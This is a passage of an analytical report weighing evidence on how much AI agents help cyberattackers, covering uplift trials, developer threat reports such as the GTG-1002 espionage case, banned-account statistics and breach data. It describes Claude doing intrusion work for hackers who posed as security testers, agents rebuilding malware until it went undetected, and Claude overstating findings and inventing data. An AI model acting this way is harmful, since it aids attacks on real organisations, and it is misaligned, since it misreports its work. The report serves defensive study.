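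There is little evidence from novices using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent on CTF challenges, without a comparison group. In the competition studied by Tang and colleagues, 85% of participants with neither hacking nor AI expertise solved at most one challenge, but they were directing an assistant, not leaving an agent to work alone. Among those with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 91% solved several. Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so this second group may have had more hacking experience than that description suggests.

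Novices may also get more refusals than researchers do. In the same competition, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards occurred in conversations with novice AI users, and one participant was refused after bluntly asking for a target's social security number. The autonomous agents did not have these problems on the same challenges.

RAND's conclusion needs further support before it can be applied to real systems. A CTF challenge comes with a target and a goal, but a criminal has to choose a victim, find something worth stealing and avoid getting caught. One real case provides some support. An attacker gave agents vague instructions such as "recon this" and breached at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). This shows that someone with limited skill can succeed, but not how likely a typical novice is to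 succeed, because we don't know how many similar people tried and failed.

### A trial that would separate the explanations

Researchers could randomly assign novices to five groups to find out how much the model and the agent each contribute. One group would have only the internet. The others would use an older model as a chatbot, the same model as an agent, a newer model as a chatbot, or the newer model as an agent. The table shows invented completion rates for such a trial.

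| | No AI | August 2025 model | April 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | | |
| Chatbot | | 10% | 25% |
| Agent | | 30% | 90% |

In this example, the newer model adds 15 points for people using a chatbot (25 − 10), and switching from a chatbot to an agent adds 20 points for people using the older model (30 − 10). If these gains added up, novices using the newer model as an agent would reach 10 + 15 + 20 = 45%. They reach 90%, so the other 45 points come from combining the newer model with the agent. RAND's trial corresponds to the internet group and the group using the older model as a chatbot. The retest used the newer model as an agent but had no novices directing it.

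If RAND is right about novices, this trial needn't be large. With about 20 people per group, a two-sided test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 50%. Five groups of 20 would be 100 people, fewer than RAND recruited. The estimate of 45 extra points from the combination would have a margin of error of about 33 points, small enough to distinguish it from zero.

Every group would need the same challenges and time limit. Installing the agent should be part of the task, because RAND identifies it as a remaining barrier. The researchers would have to reset each target after every attempt, so that nobody benefits from an earlier break-in. They could also run each model alone to see whether the novices helped or hindered the agent.

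### What the simulated targets leave untested

Even this trial would check only whether people benefit from a model, not whether the targets resemble real ones. Participants in the Cambridge trial grew real cells, although the virus was harmless, but RAND's participants attacked the same kind of simulated system that developers use to test models. If these systems are easier to break into than a real company's network, both the agents' scores and the participants' completion rates will exaggerate what an attacker could do.

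Like "The Last Ones", RAND's targets had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack skills alone doesn't measure. A fair comparison with a real network would include defenders who also use AI.

Sperisen and colleagues also think that CTF challenges may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models, and they call for tests in which people try to detect and stop the attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI has since made its targets harder, but its newest range has automated protection and no human defenders, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Tests with active defenders would cost much more to build, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

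## Developers' reports on individual cyber intrusions

AI companies keep records of how people use their models, so they can sometimes see what attackers did during a hacking campaign. In 2025, Anthropic described two campaigns in which hackers had used Claude to break into organisations. Many security researchers doubted its account of the second, partly because Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Evidence from 2026 makes the company's general description of AI-assisted hacking more believable, but little of it directly concerns the disputed campaign.

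### How a developer builds a case

An investigation can start with the developer's monitoring or with a tip from outside. Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. In one case, OpenAI (2025) found that somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

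The main evidence is the record of each conversation. If the hacker used an agent, the record can also include the commands the agent ran and the results it received. Investigators can't take all of this at face value, because people lie to models. The hackers in both 2025 campaigns told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. People also exaggerate their successes. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the people behind a Russian propaganda campaign asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they'd had nothing to do with them. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed.

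Investigators try to identify hackers by comparing their targets, habits and equipment with those of known groups. Some hackers reveal clues themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to develop malware and posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals.

Even a careful investigation covers only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and sometimes use different models for different stages. A developer doesn't see the work done with another company's model, and it can't inspect the victims' computers. If the model's output indicates that it copied a valuable database, the developer may need the victim to confirm what the hackers took. Hackers can also use an access key stolen from a paying customer, which makes their activity appear to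 come from that customer.

### The extortion campaign of summer 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand payment for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen files. It also studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and then wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic gave no figure for ransom payments.

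Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. The case suggests that one person attacked many organisations quickly, but we don't know how many the same person would have attacked without Claude. Readers also had to trust Anthropic's description, because the sample instructions and ransom notes it published were simulations of the originals. The company said it had shared technical indicators with "key partners".

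### The espionage campaign, GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. It spent ten days working out the campaign's extent while banning accounts and notifying victims. It published the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some news coverage confused the two numbers. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, puts the number of breached organisations at 30 or more. If the handful was five, the hackers got into about one target in six. That is still serious, particularly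 since the Claude models of the time had struggled with hard hacking challenges in simulated tests.

Human operators chose the targets and had Claude investigate them, look for weaknesses, write exploit code, collect passwords and search stolen data for anything valuable. The operators decided when to move from investigating to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. Anthropic found signs that the operators later passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

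### Where the figure of 80% to 90% comes from

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, based on the number and speed of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude also took in much more data than it produced as text. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material itself, since it would have written more if it had been explaining things to a person.

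The speed of the requests is strong evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how much of the important work was automated. An ordinary scanning program can also send several requests per second, and one human decision may matter more than a thousand requests.

Anthropic puts the human share of the whole effort at 10% to 20%, but it's also unclear what this percentage measures. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours stealing and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in each example was between about 1% and 14% (in the first, 2 minutes out of 242 and 10 minutes out of 70). Anthropic may have counted something other than time, or other parts of the operation may have needed more human work.

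The percentage also leaves out preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had to build the system that ran Claude, and that this was the hardest part. "You still need a human operator," he said. He estimated that without that system, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. His estimate is easier to interpret than the percentage because it describes the labor the hackers saved, but it is one person's judgment and doesn't include the unknown amount of time they spent building the system.

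Claude also often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A capture-the-flag challenge avoids the problem because the hidden string shows whether the model has succeeded. Spies have no such way to check a model's claims during a real intrusion, and a false one might lead them to pursue worthless data or use a password that triggers an alarm.

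### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a computer the hackers used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation that finds the same traces in its records can infer that it was attacked too. Without these traces, defenders couldn't tell whether GTG-1002 had also attacked their organisations.

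Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a similar complaint from djnn, a hacking specialist. Djnn expected such a report to name the hackers' tools and list their techniques using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods maintained by the nonprofit MITRE.

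Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to publish them. Private sharing can protect the organisations that receive the indicators, but it doesn't help other companies or let independent researchers check Anthropic's account.

Beaumont also objected that the hackers had used off-the-shelf tools that defenders already know how to detect. Anthropic agreed that the tools were mostly standard but concluded that hackers could achieve more by coordinating ordinary tools than by inventing new ones, and that others could easily do the same. Both points can be true, since a well-defended company might detect the same tools whether a person or a model is running them, while a poorly defended one might now face more attackers who can use them.

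Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done as well with standard tools. Anthropic couldn't answer this by publishing every indicator of compromise, because indicators can only confirm that an attack happened.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's chief information security officer had claimed that a Claude model could find complex software vulnerabilities. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug in the example and the fix.

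Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are powerful, which is a reason to want better evidence but doesn't show that the intrusions didn't happen. LeCun may also have had a conflict of interest, since his employer competed with Anthropic and released open models.

The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with the equipment and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, as well as targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. This schedule is weak evidence because another group could easily imitate it. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the details.

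Several people wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they could use a Chinese one without being watched. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send the US government a message. A simpler possibility is that Claude was better at the work and the hackers expected to avoid detection long enough to do it. There is little evidence for either explanation.

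Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the doubts about autonomy, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some critics had called the whole account "made up". The published criticisms show that Anthropic hadn't given outsiders enough evidence to verify the campaign or the percentage, but they don't show that either was false.

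### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For several cases, it includes indicators of compromise, such as the hackers' internet addresses and domains. This addresses one of the main objections to the GTG-1002 report, which lacked such indicators, although the new ones are for different campaigns.

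The table shows the three main cyber cases. All the results are Anthropic's own findings.

| Case | Suspected operators | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including military drone technology |
| GTG-50014 | Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Took more than a terabyte from one company and reached the data of other companies' customers |
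| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Stole student and citizen records and searched for unknown software flaws |

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing people to deceive to organizing what it had stolen. Its agents also checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, and if so, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This could be an important change, because defenders have traditionally relied on new detections to slow attackers down. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can "at least in theory" adapt faster than defenders can respond.

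The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave the AI a general goal and left it to work out the details. In one theft, they spent about 34 hours taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (digital passes that let someone into an account without a password) from over 40 corporate customers of a software provider. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the hackers started with one stolen token and gained full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

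Anthropic doesn't compare those times, which sound fast, with the times for similar thefts carried out without AI. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of effort, because once someone can access the store that holds them, copying 2,100 may take little more work than copying ten.

The group GTG-10007 had Claude search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment, even while the operators were away. One search produced more than a dozen flaws in a month, though Anthropic calls these only "possible". Anthropic also reports that the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the operation as the work of two undergraduates, but Anthropic says they were two of several operators. The two studied in a school of computer engineering,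 and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

This matters because Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Attacks by an experienced espionage group and by computer students with relevant training do little to support that claim. A better example is a French-speaking hacktivist, also in the September report, who apparently worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. But this is only one motivated person's use of AI, and it doesn't show how skilled that person already was. The hacktivist had also built a custom tool for finding exposed access keys.

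### What Anthropic means by uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and it looks for changes in speed, scale and depth. Speed increases if a theft takes three hours instead of three days, and scale increases if a group attacks 40 companies at once when it could have managed only five without AI. Depth is harder to define, but an example might be understanding an unfamiliar system well enough to get further inside it.

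Anthropic's investigators have no control group, so they have to estimate from experience how much difference AI made. They don't give a numerical estimate in any of these cases.

The company also warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some attackers have done, but not how often attackers succeed or how most of them use Claude. A dataset of 832 banned accounts is more useful for those questions.

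Anthropic also observed that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and that in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. A campaign in which AI does 90% of the work is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than one in which it does half.

None of the operations depended on a completely new kind of attack. The hackers relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched systems. They also used some previously unknown software flaws, as hackers have long done.

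### Microsoft's account of the Russian campaign

Some evidence for GTG-20006 comes from outside Anthropic. In July 2026, before Anthropic published the case, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described hackers who had taken over hotel wireless networks and used them to attack guests. Anthropic says this was part of the same operation.

The two accounts match in several ways. Both companies connect the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Both say the hackers redirected hotel guests to fake pages that delivered malware, and broke into Microsoft 365 accounts. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and the malware Microsoft examined disguised itself as a "Cloud Sync Service".

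Microsoft published the addresses, domains and file fingerprints it found. It also noted that the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the activity eight days earlier. This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign or was misled by someone pretending to be a Russian spy.

Microsoft's evidence about AI is less detailed. The company says the hackers used AI to support a "significant portion" of their operations. It thought AI might have helped write a password-stealing program, because the code had a consistent style and detailed comments. Microsoft also saw the hackers change their main malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's description of agents rebuilding it, although a team of programmers could do that too.

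The two investigations weren't fully independent. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so some of what it knew about the hackers' use of AI may have come from them. Microsoft's report therefore supports Anthropic's account of the attacks much more strongly than its account of how much Claude did. The report makes Anthropic's investigators more credible in general, but it concerns a different group from GTG-1002, so it can't confirm GTG-1002's 30 targets or the estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

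### Faster work without new abilities

In the autumn of 2025, a month before Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reached a less dramatic conclusion. It said attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new tactics or new offensive abilities. The company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including propaganda operations and scams.

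Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering team, called the improvements "incremental efficiency gains", according to Scripps News. He said the models had refused clearly malicious requests. The Stack reports that attackers had used OpenAI's models to make basic prototypes of software for controlling infected computers, which OpenAI considered low to middling in quality.

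The two companies disagree less than their wording suggests. In 2026, Anthropic also found no completely new kind of attack, and OpenAI never denied that AI saves attackers time. An efficiency gain can be dangerous if it is large enough. One person can't carry out a campaign that needs ten people, but an AI system that does the work of the other nine would give that person a new ability without any new method of attack.

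The companies may also have seen different kinds of misuse. The attackers in OpenAI's report mostly used ChatGPT for help with tasks such as writing code and phishing messages, while GTG-1002 built a system in which Claude acted as an agent. OpenAI's finding is a year old and predates its first model with a High cyber rating, so it isn't a reliable guide to what attackers can do with newer models. OpenAI also has its own commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work.

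Working from the victims' side, the security firm Volexity reported in October 2025 with "a high degree of confidence" that a suspected Chinese group, UTA0388, was using language models in its attacks. In an explanation quoted by The Stack, Volexity said that no single clue could prove this. The firm relied on the speed and variety of the group's campaigns, together with senseless decisions that a human attacker would be less likely to make.

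That same month, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with public reports on UTA0388. The account holders wrote in Chinese, were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and used ChatGPT for phishing and for writing scripts. A security firm had inferred the use of AI from the attacks, and OpenAI had found what looked like the same people among its users. The match isn't certain, because OpenAI didn't say that all the accounts belonged to UTA0388, but the two findings together are better evidence that the group used AI than either alone. They support a modest claim that AI helped with routine tasks and don't suggest that a model ran the attacks.

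According to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), US officials told the New York Times in December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies. The hackers allegedly used Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. If confirmed, this would be a case of AI-assisted espionage that came to light without an AI developer's report. CISA declined to comment, and the article gives no details of what Artex did or how much the hackers depended on it.

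### Whether automation helps attackers more than defenders

Even if AI makes hackers faster, it might help defenders more. An intruder has to work in an unfamiliar network without being noticed, so mistakes can get them caught. If each action has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, someone who needs 20 careful actions has a 67% chance of avoiding every alarm (0.98²⁰), while an agent that tries 100 things has only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰). Mistakes do less harm to defenders. If an agent searching a company's own network reports ten weaknesses and nine are false, the staff lose some time but can still fix the tenth.

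GTG-1002 fits this argument fairly well. Claude's false claims created extra work for the hackers, and their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic's investigators also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data the campaign left behind.

The argument is weaker for criminals who don't need to stay hidden for long. If they can take control of a company's systems in three hours, an alarm helps only if somebody responds within that time. GTG-20006 also weakens the argument, because its agents were designed to make each action less likely to raise an alarm. If the chance per action fell from 2% to 0.2%, an agent that took 100 actions would still have an 82% chance of avoiding every alarm.

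An AI system could give defenders a list of weaknesses every morning, but someone would still have to fix them. The security specialist Daniel Card, quoted by The Stack, complained that most organisations can't even get people to choose good passwords or update the servers they know about.

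## Counts of cyber misuse across banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), is the best source for a broader picture of what attackers ask a model to do. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most used Claude to develop malware and to avoid detection. Few used it to move through a victim's network, which is a large part of what the cyber ranges test.

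### How Anthropic chose and counted

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned other accounts during the year, but the analysis includes only those with enough detail to show which techniques the person used. The researchers matched a summary of each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue, which groups techniques under 14 tactics, or goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The accounts covered 482 techniques across all 14 tactics, with 13,873 observations.

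An observation appears to be one technique recorded once for one account, because the mean of 16.7 observations per account (13,873 / 832) is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. If so, someone who broke into 50 machines with one method would add one observation, the same as someone who tried it once. The observations would then show the variety of techniques people used Claude for, but not how often they used each one.

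The way Anthropic chose the accounts could also distort the results. Requiring detail probably favours people who used Claude as an agent, because an agent leaves a record of its commands and their results. And if Anthropic bans someone still writing malware, the dataset can't show what that person would have asked for once inside a network.

### What people used Claude for

| Activity | Share of accounts |
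|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

An account can appear in several rows. The 69% figure represents 574 accounts, 560 of which used Claude for malware. Several of the other activities are ways to avoid detection, and 84.4% of accounts used Claude for at least one such technique.

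Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude for *lateral movement*, which means getting from one machine to others on the same network. Lateral movement makes up 0.7% of observations, or about 97 of the 13,873. This share is much lower because those 54 accounts also used Claude for many other things. The 6.5% better shows how many of these attackers sought this kind of help.

The 55.9% for collecting data looks odd beside these figures, since an attacker normally has to get into a computer before taking anything from it. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the same dataset, Anthropic counted a technique whether Claude carried it out or only wrote code for it. This probably explains the oddity, because a program that steals files would count as data collection even if nobody ever ran it. Some of the 54 accounts may likewise have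 asked for lateral movement tools without using them.

Four in five accounts misused the agent Claude Code, whereas the participants in RAND's trial used chatbots. The trial therefore didn't test the kind of tool that most of these attackers used. But a person can use Claude Code to write malware without letting it run an attack, so the share of accounts that misused it isn't an estimate of how many attacks were automated.

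### Whether the simulated tests measure the right skills

AISI's range "The Last Ones" tests what an agent can do once it is inside a network, whereas most of the banned accounts wanted help with earlier stages of an attack. Attackers may have rarely asked for help inside a network because the models weren't good at it. For most of that year, the available Claude models had trouble keeping to a long plan, and the first model to finish the range came out after the study period. Low demand for this help from weaker models is therefore weak evidence of what attackers would ask of a stronger one.

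The few people who used Claude inside networks may also be the most dangerous. Accounts that used it for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The comparison is partly circular, because the score includes the damage a person could do, and someone already moving through a network can do more. Still, a test of severe risks can reasonably concentrate on a rare activity if that activity leads to the worst outcomes.

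A more serious problem is that the range doesn't test the most common kind of misuse, which is avoiding detection. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, so a model could become much better at hiding without scoring any higher.

Researchers at Google DeepMind had noticed this gap a year earlier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawn from Google's threat-intelligence data and covering over 20 countries. The attempts ranged from researching published software flaws to automating the theft of data from hacked Gmail accounts. The total doesn't show how often the AI was useful, because it counts attempts. The data include known hacking groups' use of Google's own Gemini models, so this count, like Anthropic's, relies partly on a developer's records.

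Rodriguez and colleagues used these attempts and other incident data to choose seven common types of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then looked for the stages that cost attackers the most time, money or skill, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges based on those stages. It solved 11:

| Skill tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
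| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information about a target | 11% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 6% |

The model is long out of date, and the percentages rest on few challenges (they are consistent with 6 of 15 for avoiding detection and 1 of 16 for exploiting flaws). But the model did best at the two kinds of tasks that Anthropic's banned users most often wanted help with. A test that covered only the exploitation of flaws would have made the model look nearly useless to attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests covered exploitation heavily but often left out evasion and *persistence* (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

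Anthropic's data also have a gap, because ATT&CK has no category for an agent that links many techniques into one attack. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts. Counting techniques therefore doesn't measure an agent's ability to carry an attack through from one step to the next, which is what a cyber range is designed to test.

### How the risk score works

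The score adds up three parts:

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the person's bad intent is, their technical skill, links to known threats, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how easily the product used could automate it |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply components such as threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the result zero. Suppose someone with obvious criminal intent uses Claude to build working malware, but there's no sign that they have used it. They might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 60. Anthropic wanted its investigators to notice such a person before there was a victim. Guru and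 colleagues explain that the total measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict that an attack will succeed.

The score doesn't measure uplift either, although the researchers sometimes discuss it as if it did. An expert who breaks into a hospital's network with a little help from Claude could score highly for skill, intent and impact, even if they would have succeeded without it.

Claude graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and Anthropic's automated safety classifiers supplied some of the impact scores. When the researchers removed the skill grades, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. The grades therefore had little effect on which accounts ranked highest, but they could still affect a trend over time. If Claude graded people a few points higher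 in the second half of the year, the overall ranking might change only slightly, but more accounts would cross from low to medium risk.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

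The 22.6-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error would be roughly 7 points if about half the accounts fell in each period. But almost all of the increase must be in the medium category, because Verizon reports that at most seven of the 793 accounts (fewer than 1%) in the earlier version of the dataset were rated high or critical.

A change in which accounts Anthropic recorded could produce a similar rise. Suppose a company records 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 higher-risk ones in the first half of a year. The higher-risk share is 500 / 1,500, or 33%. In the second half, attackers behave as before, but the company records only half as many of the low-risk accounts. It now has 500 of each, so the higher-risk share is 50%. The share would reach 56% if the number of low-risk accounts recorded fell by about 61%, to roughly 390.

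This could happen if, for example, the company started blocking simple requests automatically, leaving too little detail to analyse, or if its investigators spent more of their time on serious cases. There's no evidence that either happened at Anthropic, and a 61% fall would be large, but a smaller fall could still account for part of the rise. Percentages also can't support the researchers' separate claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because a share can rise while the total falls.

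The jump may also look bigger than the underlying change in scores. When many accounts are close to the line between low and medium, a small increase in scores moves a lot of them across it. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would lift the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Some of that rise could come from better models, since the score includes how far the model could enable the harm. A person who made the same request in both halves of the year might have scored higher in the second because Claude had improved. The risk would then have increased even though attackers were trying to do the same things.

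The researchers have some evidence that behaviour changed. In the second half, they saw 8.9% more searching for user accounts on a victim's systems and 6.2% more automated data theft, but 12% less capability development and 8.6% less phishing. This pattern is consistent with a move towards work inside networks, but the selection effect could also produce it if fewer low-risk accounts were recorded. The changes are also modest, and in the same analysis the researchers found that the balance between early and late stages of attacks stayed stable all year. Attackers probably became somewhat more ambitious, but the rise from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of how much.

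Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the number of accounts at each risk level in each half. It could also use the same version of Claude and the same rules to grade a random sample of all its cyber bans from both periods.

### What investigators found at the victims

Verizon's annual report covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. The data come from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others. Two Anthropic employees contributed to the report as research partners, and its section on how attackers use AI relies on Anthropic's accounts. The breach data are separate from those accounts, so they can serve as an outside check.

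In the Anthropic data, phishing made up 44% of the techniques for getting into a network with AI help. If AI made phishing much more successful, we might expect phishing to cause a growing share of breaches, but its share stayed at 16% in Verizon's data. Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not be enough to fool more people at the organisations it covers, though fraud against individuals could have increased without appearing in Verizon's data.

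But the number of breaches caused by phishing can change while its share stays the same. Phishing accounts for 16% of breaches whether it causes 160 out of 1,000 or 320 out of 2,000. Verizon analysed more breaches than ever before, but it also had more contributors, so we can't tell from its total whether attacks became more common.

Exploitation of software flaws looks more worrying. It made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and in the breach data it rose from 20% to 31% of initial break-ins, becoming the most common method. AI may have contributed, but organisations also fell behind on repairs, which would help attackers with or without AI. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43.

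Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. For each technique in the Anthropic data, Verizon counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This is good evidence that people mostly wanted help with familiar methods, but it can't rule out that someone invented a new one, because the analysis could record only techniques already in ATT&CK.

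Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reached a similar conclusion from over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Its staff found malware that queried language models while running, but Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the company does not consider 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions, while voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim, rose to 11%.

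Investigators who arrive after a break-in can find an unpatched server but may be unable to tell whether AI wrote the program that exploited it, and a failure to patch doesn't rule out AI help. Mandiant's finding is therefore stronger evidence against a wave of attacks run entirely by AI than against the preparatory help that was common in Anthropic's data.

Mandiant's figures also show why speed alone is weak evidence that attackers used AI. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the drop to closer cooperation, with the first group increasingly installing the second group's preferred malware during the break-in.

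### What criminals discuss among themselves

Criminal forums offer evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company's logs or on what victims notice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground. It found plenty of interest in AI but little sign that AI had helped people overcome a lack of skill. People who could already program used it to check errors and look up code. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that criminals already share. The larger effects were in areas already highly automated, such as social media bots and some romance scams.

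This seems to conflict with Anthropic's analysis, which reports more low- and mid-skill people using Claude for live operations. But Anthropic studied people it had caught misusing Claude, while Hughes and colleagues studied a much wider criminal population, including many people who may have tried AI once or never. A few low-skill attackers could benefit a lot without changing the overall pattern on the forums, and successful attackers have good reason not to post about their methods. Hughes and colleagues also deliberately excluded state hackers and serious organised crime, so their results provide little evidence about espionage campaigns.

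A study of fraud found AI use concentrated in the early stages, as Anthropic did. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on the darknet forum Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026. It sorted the communities into six stages, from learning to hack to laundering the money. Generative AI had spread widely in the communities for the first three stages, where people exchange hacking tools, stolen data and techniques. It was still largely absent from those for the last three, which cover forging identity documents, defrauding banks and laundering the proceeds.

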